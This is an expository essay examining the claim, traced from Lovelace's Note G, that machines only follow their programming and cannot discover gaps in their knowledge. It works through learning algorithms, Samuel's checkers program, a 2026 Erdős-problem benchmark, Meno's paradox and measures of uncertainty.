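# The claim that machines only follow their programming and can never discover or fill gaps in their own knowledge

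## The claim and the argument behind it

A computer program is a set of instructions that people write and a machine carries out. Many people conclude that a machine can therefore never notice that it does not know something, look for the missing information, or teach itself anything that its makers did not already put in. The idea goes back to notes that the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published in 1843, before electronic computers existed, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) still quote her in support of it. The claim combines several abilities: recognising one's own ignorance, choosing what to find out, teaching oneself, and doing any of this of one's own accord. A machine might have only some of them.

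It is hard to say how many people hold the claim, because surveys address it only indirectly. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, worked with 106 American schoolchildren in grades 3 to 8 and found that some pictured AI as applying predefined rules, which is the claim's starting point. Others thought the ability to reason was inherent in advanced technology. By grade 7, most saw AI as something that learns patterns from data. Adults do not always understand AI better. In a survey of 132 teachers, *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026), 21.5% of the answers described ChatGPT as mainly searching the internet or a database. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a paper on bias in AI, comes closest to the claim itself. It suggests that people doubt AI systems can monitor or correct themselves, but this is an interpretation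 of public opinion that no poll supports.

### The Analytical Engine and Note G

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a machine designed by the mathematician Charles Babbage. His earlier Difference Engine could only add. With its seven columns of discs it could tabulate any formula made up of powers of x up to the sixth, once a person had worked out the starting values by hand. The Analytical Engine was far more general. It would add, subtract, multiply and divide, and it would take its orders from punched cards, an idea Babbage borrowed from the Jacquard loom, where cards control the pattern in the cloth. The numbers were supplied separately from the cards that fixed the operations, so one set of operation cards would work for any numbers. The engine could also reuse its cards. Lovelace counted 330 rounds of the same three operations in a problem with ten equations, and three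 cards were enough to direct them all. The engine could also switch to different operations when a specified condition arose. In modern terms this is a programmable computer, but Babbage never built it at full scale. *Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 notes* describes her notes as the fullest account of its more advanced capabilities.

Babbage lectured on the engine in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French two years later. Lovelace translated it and added long notes, published with the translation as Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage* (1843). Menabrea began by dividing mathematics into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws and which matter can therefore carry out, and a part that needs reasoning and belongs to the understanding. The sceptic places the discovery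 of one's own ignorance in the second part.

The famous passage opens Note G of Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator*. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow an analysis but could not anticipate new truths, and its purpose was to help people use what they already knew. She said she was guarding against people's tendency to overrate a new thing and then undervalue it when it disappoints them.

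Lovelace claimed a good deal for the engine. In Note A she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could operate on. In Note F she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as people knew the series of operations. So when she restricted the engine to what people already know, she meant the methods, not the answers. She even imagined people inventing mathematical laws at random and using the engine to produce numbers from them that no one had thought of obtaining, though she considered this little more than an amusement.

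Later readers have added two things to Lovelace's Note G. One is the word "only", which does not appear in her sentence about what the engine can do. The other is the claim that no machine could ever notice what it lacks. Lovelace denied that the engine could originate truths, but she did not mention ignorance.

### The claim today

Mark Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, adds the "only" to this argument. His essay *No Ghost in the Machine*, the cover story of The American Scholar's Spring 2020 issue, interprets Lovelace's sentence to mean that a computer can do only what people know how to instruct it to do, and also that it can do all of it. He thinks the second point explains why computers keep producing feats that look like thought. In his view, each feat marks human progress in devising procedures, while the computer itself "never initiates any new action".

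The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord has based a test on the same conviction. According to Mind Matters' *Lovelace*, a machine passes only if it shows creativity clearly independent of its programming, and none has done so. Bringsjord grants that computers do things their makers never intended, but he attributes this to limited foresight, carelessness or faulty hardware and denies that it amounts to originating anything. Alan Turing had emphasized such surprises when he disputed Lovelace's view in 1950. A milder version of the claim appears in the Open University's teaching material *Machines, minds and computers*. It quotes the refrain that a machine is only as intelligent as the program it is given, accepts it as true, and then asks whether it matters where an intelligent program came from.

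Halpern's essay is more useful than most because he addresses machine learning directly. He describes a computer that learns to recognise cats from thousands of pictures, and he concedes that nobody tells it how. He replies that investigators are already working out what such programs do internally, and that once they succeed the breakthrough will turn out to be just more software. This answers people who are impressed because the program is mysterious, but it is a weak defence of the claim, which depends on where the ability to recognise cats came from. A complete explanation of how the program works would not show that a programmer put that ability there.

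Other sceptics about AI reject the idea that machines only do what programmers wrote down. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis rank machines by what they can learn. A thermostat ranks lowest because its feedback never changes its function beyond what it was built to do. Programs that learn from examples, or by playing against themselves, rank higher. Denning and Lewis still deny that any existing machine is intelligent, and they doubt that a machine could be creative by itself.

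### Programs that learn

Payroll software is an ordinary program, written by somebody who knew the tax rules and turned them into instructions. In machine learning, the instructions specify how to learn and how to compute, but not what the machine will learn. Suppose a program has to predict a number y by multiplying a number x by a third number, w. The programmer writes a rule for adjusting w instead of choosing its value. The program starts with w at 0, and after each guess it adds 0.1 × error × x to w, where the error is the true y minus the guess. If the program is given the example x = 2, y = 6, the first guess is 0 and the error is 6, so w rises to 1.2. The next guess is 2.4 and the error is 3.6, so w rises to 1.92. After enough rounds, w settles at 3. If the example is x = 2, y = 10 instead, w settles at 5 under the same instructions.

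The number w is a weight, and the process that adjusts it is training. Today's systems use neural networks, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through layers, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. No one codes these features by hand. Developers still choose the data, the goal of the training and the rule for adjusting the weights, and these choices shape what the network learns, so the sceptic has a point that needs an answer.

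A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a network that first learns to predict the next word in a text. This stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from people's judgements of the answers. In mathematics or programming, it may come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right, so no person has to supply a sample answer for each attempt.

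After training, people use the model by typing a prompt, which is a question or instruction, and the model computes a reply. The prompt is part of the context, meaning all the text the model has before it in that session, including earlier exchanges and any documents someone has added. Context can change an answer without changing the model's weights. If a user pastes in this morning's train timetable, the model can answer questions about it, but if she opens a new session without the timetable, the information is gone. For information to last in the model itself, more training has to put it into the weights. The product around a model can also include tools such as web search, which add new text to the context. The Indonesian teachers who thought that ChatGPT looks things up were therefore partly right, because the product can search the web, although the model itself does not.

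### The argument step by step

With these terms in place the argument fits into four lines.

1. A machine does only what its program specifies.
2. Whatever the program specifies, its programmers put there.
3. To recognise a gap in one's knowledge and fill it is to go beyond what the programmers put there.
4. So no machine can recognise a gap in its knowledge and fill it.

Anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth, but only if "specifies" and "put there" each keep the same meaning throughout, and it is doubtful that they do.

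Whether a machine does only what its program specifies depends on what following a program means. The toy learner followed its instructions at every step, and in that sense its program specified everything it did. But the instructions alone did not determine whether w would end at 3 or at 5, which depended on the example. A sceptic who wants the opening premise to be true of learning systems has to count the data as part of what specifies their behaviour.

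The problem is then the second premise, which depends on who or what is responsible for the contents of the weights. Programmers wrote the adjustment rule, but they did not write the 3, and they could not have written the weights of a large network if they had tried. One can reply that they put the result there indirectly by choosing the data. That reply is fair for the toy learner, which has only one example. It is harder to defend when the data are trillions of examples that no person has read through, and harder still when the learner produces its own practice material, as a program does when it plays a game against itself.

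The argument depends mainly on the premise about gaps, which in turn depends on three notions: what it takes to know that one does not know, how a machine could choose what to find out, and what counts as teaching oneself. If any gap counts, the premise is plainly false. An ordinary customer database can detect that a phone number is missing and send an email asking for it, exactly as its programmers told it to. The sceptic can fairly reply that the programmers foresaw this gap and left an empty box for it. The claim is therefore interesting only if it concerns the harder case of gaps that nobody marked in advance.

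Some sceptics may accept that a machine found and filled such a gap but still deny that the search was its own, arguing that it understood nothing and pursued only goals that people had given it. This is a different objection, and evidence about what machines can find out does not settle it.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

The fourth line is that no machine can ever do this, but people often support it with evidence for a weaker claim. Mind Matters reports that no machine has met Bringsjord's test, but this covers only the record so far. Bringsjord himself describes creativity as only "perhaps eternally missing" from computing machines. Denning and Lewis likewise observe that no working machine had reached the top of their ranking by 2019, and from there suggest that human intelligence is not computable at all.

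As a claim of impossibility, the conclusion covers every machine that anyone could build. Failures can't prove it, because the next machine may succeed, so it needs a general argument like the one above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a small example, adapted from real responses, of how little a failure shows. A model that answered without intermediate steps was given a riddle whose answer was a coffee bean. It replied "a sugar cube" and added that this fitted nicely. A model trained to reason step by step considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and the candle as poor fits, and answered correctly. Someone who had seen only the first model's answer might have concluded that machines cannot check their own guesses.

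A more modest claim is that today's machines lack this ability. Failures to find it do support this claim, provided that people have looked hard and recently. The claim needs a date, because it can be true one year and false the next. One clear counterexample among existing machines refutes both this claim and the claim that the ability is impossible.

For a case to be clear, the programmers must have supplied neither the missing answer nor a marker for that particular gap. The machine must detect the gap, act on it because it detected it, and find a correct answer. Both sides must also agree on these conditions beforehand. If every success is dismissed as "just more software" once someone explains it, as Halpern does, no evidence could count against the claim, and it is no longer a claim about what machines can do.

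The weakest version of the claim is that machines can discover and fill gaps in their own knowledge, but do so unreliably. Plenty of evidence supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information among the current failures of AI systems, and finds that existing techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. A single success cannot refute this version. Refuting it requires measuring how often a system notices its own gaps, across many questions that weren't chosen to suit it, and how often it then fills them correctly.

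## What following a program means

People who say that a machine only follows its programming may mean any of four things:

1. The code and the input together cause every step the machine takes.
2. Nothing that happens after the programmers finish can change the output.
3. The programmers could have foreseen the output.
4. The programmers supplied the knowledge in the output.

One of these can be true while another is false. When a program prints the temperature at noon, the code and the thermometer's signal cause every step, but the programmers did not know the temperature would be 14 degrees. Another program might print a random article from an encyclopaedia that its programmers wrote. They supplied every fact in the printout but could not have foreseen which article would appear.

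The sceptic's argument needs the claim about knowledge. Its second premise is that programmers put into a program everything it specifies, and this bears on whether a machine can fill gaps in its knowledge only if the programmers already knew whatever the program produces. Sceptics usually prove only that code and input cause every step, which nobody disputes, because engineers build computers to work that way. Halpern makes the stronger claim in The American Scholar when he writes that the computer "preserves our thoughts in executable form". Burck (1964) was more careful in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, writing in Fortune magazine that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of "the data and program fed into it". That is also true of the thermometer program, and it doesn't settle where the 14 degrees came from.

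The word "follows" makes it easy to confuse the two claims. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) distinguishes rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. "Stop if you see red lights" is a rule of conduct, which a person can know about and act on. "If you pinch him he will squeak" is a law of behaviour, which holds whether or not he knows it. Turing was writing about people, but the distinction also helps with programs. Someone can read the tax rules in the code of payroll software, but the code of a neural network that recognises cats consists of instructions to multiply, add and adjust, and contains no rule about cats. These instructions govern the network much as the laws of physics govern a body.

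Even in 1950, a program's output could depend on events that happened after the programmers had finished. Turing described computers with an instruction to throw a die, or do something electronically equivalent, and store the result. The code did not determine which number came up. He added that an observer can't usually tell whether a machine has such a random element, because a program that reads off the digits of π would look much the same.

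### A formula that surprises its author

A sceptic can show with very little arithmetic that surprise proves nothing about disobedience. Let r be 3.987654321, and let the first number of a series be r/10, which is 0.3987654 to seven places. The rule for every later number is:

next number = r × current number × (1 − current number)

The second number is therefore 3.987654321 × 0.3987654 × 0.6012346, or 0.9560464. The next three are 0.1675681, 0.5562341 and 0.9843035. Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map. The numbers jump about between 0 and 1, and the person who chose the formula can't guess the hundredth any better than a stranger could. The series is also extremely sensitive to its starting value and to r. If the last digit of r changes from 1 to 2, the new series stays close to the old one at first, but the gap roughly doubles at each step, and within thirty or forty steps the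 two no longer resemble each other.

Yet the program has done only what its author told it to do, and a second run on the same computer prints the same numbers. The author is surprised because people can do little arithmetic in their heads. A program that averaged the outputs of a hundred billion of these formulas would still be carrying out arithmetic that somebody had specified.

This is a good point against one of Turing's replies to Lovelace. He considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry and made mistakes. The logistic map surprises people for much the same reason, and nobody would credit it with originating anything. Turing expected critics to attribute the surprise to a creative act of his own mind, and he replied that finding a person or a book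 surprising takes just as much of a creative act.

More usefully, he traced the objection to the mistaken assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once, which leads people to see no value in merely working consequences out. The logistic map supports him, since its author knew r and the rule but did not know the hundredth number until a machine computed it.

To say that the author "could have foreseen" the hundredth number may mean only that the author could have carried out the program by hand. In that sense programmers can foresee the output of any program that has no random element, provided they have its input, but they often can't know the result without going through the steps. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier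 ones. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, dated the change in ordinary practice to the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s. Its programmers wrote rules of the form "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of this kind, try this method". The program applied a rule whenever it was needed, so the programmers did not have to anticipate when that would be or which method would work.

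The logistic map is still a poor model of a learner, because nothing it computes improves the way it handles the next number. It receives no examples and has no errors to correct. A sceptic would credit any cleverness in the result to whoever chose r, no matter how many people were involved, and for this formula the sceptic would be right. Its numbers do not represent anything in the world, so they cannot be right or wrong about it, and a program like this contains no knowledge whose origin could be disputed.

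### One program, two behaviours

The simplest program that does learn in this sense is a perceptron, a single artificial unit of the kind that Frank Rosenblatt built into a machine around 1960. Suppose it has two switches, left and right, which count as 1 when on and 0 when off. Each switch has a weight, and both weights start at 0. The program multiplies each switch by its weight, adds the two results and answers 1 if the total is greater than 1. Otherwise it answers 0. It then compares its answer with the correct one, which comes with the example:

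- If it answered 0 and should have answered 1, it adds 1 to the weight of every switch that was on.
- If it answered 1 and should have answered 0, it subtracts 1 from those weights.
- If it was right, it changes nothing.

A standard perceptron also adjusts the threshold, which stays at 1 here to keep the arithmetic short.

The same program can be trained on AND, where the correct answer is 1 only when both switches are on. With both weights at 0, the program answers 0 every time. That is right for three of the four examples and wrong when both switches are on, so each weight rises to 1. On the next round, a single switch gives a total of 1, which is not greater than 1, so the answer is 0. Both switches give 2, so the answer is 1. All four answers are now correct after one correction.

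The same program can be trained on OR, starting again from 0. The correct answer is now 1 when at least one switch is on. The right switch alone gives 0, which is wrong, so its weight rises to 1. The same happens with the left switch. On the second round each switch alone gives a total of 1, which is still not enough, so both weights rise to 2. From then on every answer is correct.

| Switches on | Total after AND (weights 1, 1) | Answer | Total after OR (weights 2, 2) | Answer |
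|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The two learners have identical code. The data made them different after the programmer had finished, just as it led the one-weight learner to settle at 3 or at 5.

The program also limits what the machine can learn from examples. No set of examples will teach this unit to answer 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Each weight would have to be greater than 1 while their sum was no more than 1, which is impossible. A network with an extra layer of units can learn it. The sceptic is right that design matters, but in this case the examples determine what the machine learns within the limits set by the design.

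A better reply for the sceptic is that somebody wrote the answers down. The teacher already knew the AND function and showed the program all four cases, so the program learned nothing its teacher didn't know. The premise becomes true again if the sceptic replaces "programmers" with "programmers and teachers".

### The child machine

Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, could in fifty years program a machine to converse well enough to pass for a person. He suggested it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind, which he compared to a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and then educate it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. Because rewards and punishments carry so little information, the teacher would also need a language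 for giving it orders. Turing had built a simple child machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

Turing also addressed how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules already describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules never change, and that learning alters lesser rules which hold only for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In the perceptron, the instruction for correcting errors is like the constitution, and the weights are like ordinary laws passed under it.

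Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines were part of Turing's answer to Lovelace and not, as others had thought, to a separate objection from mathematical logic. Turing's text supports this reading. Before discussing surprise, he promised to return to the whole question under the heading of learning machines, and in that section he referred to Lovelace by name. His most quoted reply, the one about surprise, was therefore not his main one.

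The child machine is a stronger reply, but part of the case for it has the same weakness as the appeal to surprise. Turing pointed out that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, which makes it strange to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. But ignorance of the mechanism proves little. The person who programmed the logistic map could not guess its hundredth number either, and people teach children without knowing what happens in their brains. A better test is whether a pupil can end up with knowledge the teacher never had.

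### A program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was an early case. It looked several moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score, which was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

A feature might be how many pieces a player is ahead, or how freely they can move. The program learned by storing positions it had met, along with the results of analysing them, which in effect let it look further ahead in later games. It also learned by adjusting the weights in the sum as it played.

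Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who had written its program. He gave the program the rules of the game, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that people thought might matter, some of which overlapped. He did not give it the features' weights or signs, so it had to learn from games how much each feature mattered and whether it was good or bad for the player.

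Whatever the program learned about the value of those features was knowledge Samuel had not supplied. That knowledge was modest, since beating one's programmer is a lower standard than beating an expert, and Samuel had chosen the features himself.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener took this checkers program as evidence against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limits, and that this makes them both useful and dangerous. He granted that the program could consider only a fixed list of factors, but he found originality in its tactics and in the detailed weighting of its strategy. He also reported that it was clumsy in the endgame, because it valued positions there by the same weights as in the rest of the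 game, when a nearly empty board calls for something different. A person, not the program, noticed this weakness, and Wiener suggested having the machine work out a separate policy for the endgame.

Samuel answered Wiener in Science that September, taking the sceptic's side. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

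It seems odd that Samuel, whose program learned to beat him, should say this. His answer makes sense as a statement about goals and methods, since he had decided that the machine should win at checkers and how it should adjust its weights. As a statement about knowledge, it does not fit his own 1959 account, in which the program found the correct weights without his knowing them. Nor did Samuel think that machines had reached their limits. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), his comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, he criticised Wiener for treating what was difficult for computers as impossible.

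### Surprise and originality

Some sceptics accept that a program can come up with a move nobody taught it but deny that this counts as originality. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, played move 37, whose value none of the experts had anticipated. Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, argues that Turing lost something when he turned Lovelace's point about originating into a point about surprise. Move 37 was one of many legal moves in a game with about 10^170 possibilities, and it mattered because it upset assumptions the experts shared. Delacroix says the move required only operational autonomy, which a pupil has after mastering long division, whereas originality requires creative autonomy, the ability to interpret a set of shared expectations and make something new of them.

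Delacroix is right about surprise, as the logistic map shows. But the fact that move 37 was already among the legal moves is weak evidence against its originality, because every sonnet is already among the possible strings of letters. Her case depends on requiring originality to involve interpreting what other people expect, and discovery doesn't require that. Someone who works out which of two drugs cures an infection has filled a gap in knowledge, whether or not they have challenged anybody's expectations. Machines could therefore fall short of Delacroix's standard for originality and still discover things.

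*Can computers surprise us?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021), a longer version of the argument, asks whether a learning machine can itself be surprised. As some systems take in more data, their uncertainty about their own model of the world can fall almost to zero, and they may then fail to recognise evidence that the model is wrong. This is closer to the sceptic's concern than move 37 is, because a machine that cannot be surprised will have difficulty detecting gaps in its own knowledge.

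### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics give a cleaner test than games, because nobody knows the answer and a proof is either valid or not. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he thought especially difficult and interesting, and the research organisation Epoch AI turned them into a test called FrontierMath Erdős. In the test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. The model works without human help or internet access, but it has tools for calculation and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working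 time. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that it proves the exact statement.

Of the five models tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four solved none.

One of the two solutions concerns the primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers in a set. For example, the pairs in {1, 3, 5} have sums 4, 6 and 8, and the only primes that divide any of these are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that for a set of n numbers, the count of such primes grows at least as fast as log n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n, and over repeated attempts it found three proofs that appear to be distinct.

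The other is about how many colours it takes to colour the points of a network so that points joined by a line have different colours. In some infinite networks, any finite part needs only two colours once a few lines are removed, where "a few" may grow very slowly with the number of points. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are enough if the growth is slow enough.

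Adamczewski and Bloom also ran attempts with larger budgets. These attempts do not count towards the score, but they added three results, bringing Astra's total to five. One of the three disproved a 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem.

Astra left 63 of the 68 problems unsolved. The researchers ran 172 complete attempts on 56 of these, between two and five for each, and none succeeded. Of the five problems Astra did solve, it solved two in only one attempt out of three. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded that breakthroughs of this kind are real but still fairly uncommon. Some failures may come from the format, since a model can find a correct argument but use up its budget while writing it in Lean. An earlier proof by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical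 prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

More solutions followed quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The same page reports that the training data of every model Epoch AI had tested was too old to contain any of these solutions.

Even rare successes show that a machine can find a result it was not given. As far as anyone knows, nobody had the √n result before Astra found it, so its programmers did not supply it, and the data did not contain it either.

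### The sceptic's reply about human-made data

The sceptic can still say that everything in such a result comes from people, who wrote the mathematics the model learned from, designed the network and chose its training goal. On this view, the machine has only rearranged what they gave it.

Sometimes an apparent discovery by a machine is knowledge that people had already published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had actually found published papers that Bloom had not known about, which was useful to anyone who wanted the references (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

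FrontierMath Erdős guards against this by using problems with no known solution. "Derived from human work" then has to mean something weaker than copying, and may mean that the model combined ideas people already had. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that this is often so, and warn that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. But a new combination can itself be the missing knowledge. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved a different Erdős problem, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between two areas of mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* presents this as a sign that undescribed knowledge can be hidden in data people already have.

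The sceptic may instead mean that the result follows logically from what people put in. Every proof in Lean follows from the axioms, but so do the proofs that people write. By this standard, a mathematician who proves a new theorem from existing axioms has discovered nothing, because whoever wrote down the axioms had already supplied the theorem.

The reply also shifts the claim from programmers, who were supposed to have supplied all the machine's knowledge, to everyone whose writing ended up in the training data. Most of these people never wrote a program or thought about the problem in question. It is reasonable to say that a language model depends on human culture, which is a good reason to give them credit, but this does not show that any of them had the answer. Some data also do not come from human minds. The thermometer's reading came from the weather, and Samuel's program learned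 its weights from games of checkers, some of them against a copy of itself.

### Brains and physical law

Defenders of machine learning often reply that a brain obeys the laws of physics as strictly as a computer obeys its code. If obeying such laws ruled out new knowledge, it would rule it out for people too. Turing made a similar point when he asked who could be certain that their original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by a teacher. Minsky suggested replacing the sceptic's sentence "computers can't do this because they have no thoughts" with the statement that they can't do it because all they can do is execute incredibly intricate processes, perhaps millions at a time. The objection then looks weaker, though Minsky did not claim that this settles anything. He argued that people know little about the limits of computers and just as little about how their own minds work.

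Samuel anticipated this reply and rejected it. In the passage that Today in Science History quotes, he wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Other sceptics hold that a person's mind largely writes its own program. These are serious positions about the mind, but they do not show that machines cannot discover anything. Even if human thought escapes physical causation, a system without that freedom can still arrive at knowledge its makers lacked, as Samuel's own program did.

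The comparison with brains shows only that a system whose behavior is caused can still make discoveries. A kettle also obeys the laws of physics, but it can't prove theorems, so we need evidence about a particular machine to tell whether it discovers anything.

### What survives of the premise

The premise "Whatever the program specifies, its programmers put there" is true of payroll software and of a model that retrieves a published proof, but it is false as a rule about all machines. Samuel's weights are a small counterexample, and the proofs in FrontierMath Erdős are counterexamples involving knowledge that mathematicians wanted and did not have. The argument therefore can't establish that no machine could fill a gap in its knowledge. A sceptic can keep the premise true by counting data, random draws and logical consequences as things programmers "put there", but then it no longer implies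 that the programmers knew the answer.

Samuel's point about human intentions holds up better. He chose his program's goal and the features it could consider. People also chose each of the 68 problems and wrote or checked its formal statement. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Astra filled gaps in human knowledge that people had already identified. Its proofs are no evidence that a machine can find such a gap itself or tell when it doesn't know something.

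## What it means to know that one does not know

In Plato's *Meno*, written around 385 BC, Socrates and Meno try to define virtue and fail. Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing at all what it is, or recognise it if they find it. Socrates turns the puzzle into a dilemma (80d–e). People can't search for what they know, because they already have it, and they can't search for what they don't know, because they don't know what to search for. If the dilemma holds, neither people nor machines can set out to fill gaps in their own knowledge.

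Socrates replies that the soul knew everything before birth and that learning is recollection. To demonstrate this, he draws a square with sides of two feet for an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry, and asks him how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy confidently says four feet, which gives an area of 16 square feet instead of 8. He tries three feet, which gives 9, then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates's further questions lead him to the answer, the diagonal of the first square. Socrates explains discovery much as Samuel explained his checkers program, by saying that whatever comes out was already there.

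The dilemma has a simpler solution. A question divides up the possibilities. "Which of these three boxes holds the key?" divides them into three, with the key in the first, second or third box. Someone can represent all three possibilities without knowing which is true, and they have the answer once they rule out two. The dilemma works only because "what they don't know" can mean either the question or the answer, and someone needs to know only the question to start searching.

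The possibilities don't have to form a short list. The boy could not list every square, but with Socrates' help he could work out the area of any square he proposed, which is how he rejected the squares with areas of 16 and 9. This deals with Meno's other worry, about recognising the answer, because a question gives the searcher a test they can apply to answers they have never seen before.

### Known and unknown unknowns

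A known unknown is a question that a system can represent but has no answer to, such as an empty phone number field in a customer database. An unknown unknown is a question that the system does not represent at all. A surgeon in 1800 could wonder whether his patient would survive the fever that often followed an operation, but not which bacteria his hands had carried to the wound, because he had no idea that bacteria caused the fever.

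Unknown unknowns are hard for people to find too, because nothing shows them which questions they have failed to ask. Nobody can give a current example of their own, since naming one turns it into a known unknown. People usually find them when a prediction fails or somebody else asks the question. A machine can get a similar but cruder warning if its list of possibilities includes "none of these", which lets it register that the truth lies outside the list but not what the truth is.

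Having the question is also not enough to know that one does not know the answer. The boy understood what Socrates was asking and was sure of a wrong answer. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on whether language models can monitor themselves, reports that students who do badly also often overestimate their abilities and prepare too little, while underconfident students can waste effort. The survey adds that training and experience improve these judgements, even in children as young as three. Knowing what one does not know is therefore a skill that people have to varying degrees, and it would be odd to require a machine to have it perfectly before crediting it with any.

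### Four abilities

"Noticing that it doesn't know" can describe at least four abilities, each building on the one before. Suppose a post office uses a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and one envelope has a digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

1. The system is uncertain. Its output gives 55% to the 1 and 45% to the 7, but the rest of the software simply takes the larger number and prints a 1.
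2. It has an internal signal of its uncertainty. The software calculates how evenly the percentages are spread and stores the result.
3. It uses the signal to decide what to do. If the spread is too even, it sends the envelope to a human sorter.
4. It identifies which piece of information is missing. It works out that the street name would settle the matter, because only one of the two towns has a street of that name, and it reads that line of the address.

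Psychologists use the word metacognition for monitoring one's own knowledge or thinking and using the result to guide one's actions. The second ability is monitoring and the third is control, and together they form the loop that Liu and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues also complain that researchers on language models use the term loosely, often only for revising an answer, so a claim that a machine "has metacognition" may mean little more than that it revises its answers.

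The third ability can still count as a counterexample even though it is easy to program. The programmers wrote the rule for doubtful digits and supplied the question "which digit is this?", but the machine had to detect for itself that it could not read this envelope. A sceptic has a stronger objection in the machine's reliance on a question it was given. If someone writes a symbol that is not a digit, the network still divides 100% among the ten digits and may well give most of it to one of them. The fourth ability raises the same issue, since a machine may choose the missing information from a menu that programmers wrote or may have to frame the question on its own.

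### Entropy, calibration and discrimination

Entropy measures how uncertain a system is about a question. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A system that is certain has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit, and three give about 1.58 bits. The doubtful digit, at 55% and 45%, gives 0.99 bits, so the network has hardly begun to settle between the two. The average amount by which a question would reduce entropy is useful for choosing what to ask, but entropy alone already describes how open a question is.

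Entropy measures uncertainty only over the possibilities that the system represents. If a searcher gives one third to each of three boxes and the key is in a drawer, the entropy is 1.58 bits, which doesn't account for the drawer. After the searcher looks in two of the boxes, the entropy falls to 0, and the searcher is wrongly certain that the key is in the third. Low entropy therefore doesn't prove knowledge, and someone has to compare a system's answers with the correct ones to find out whether its certainty is justified.

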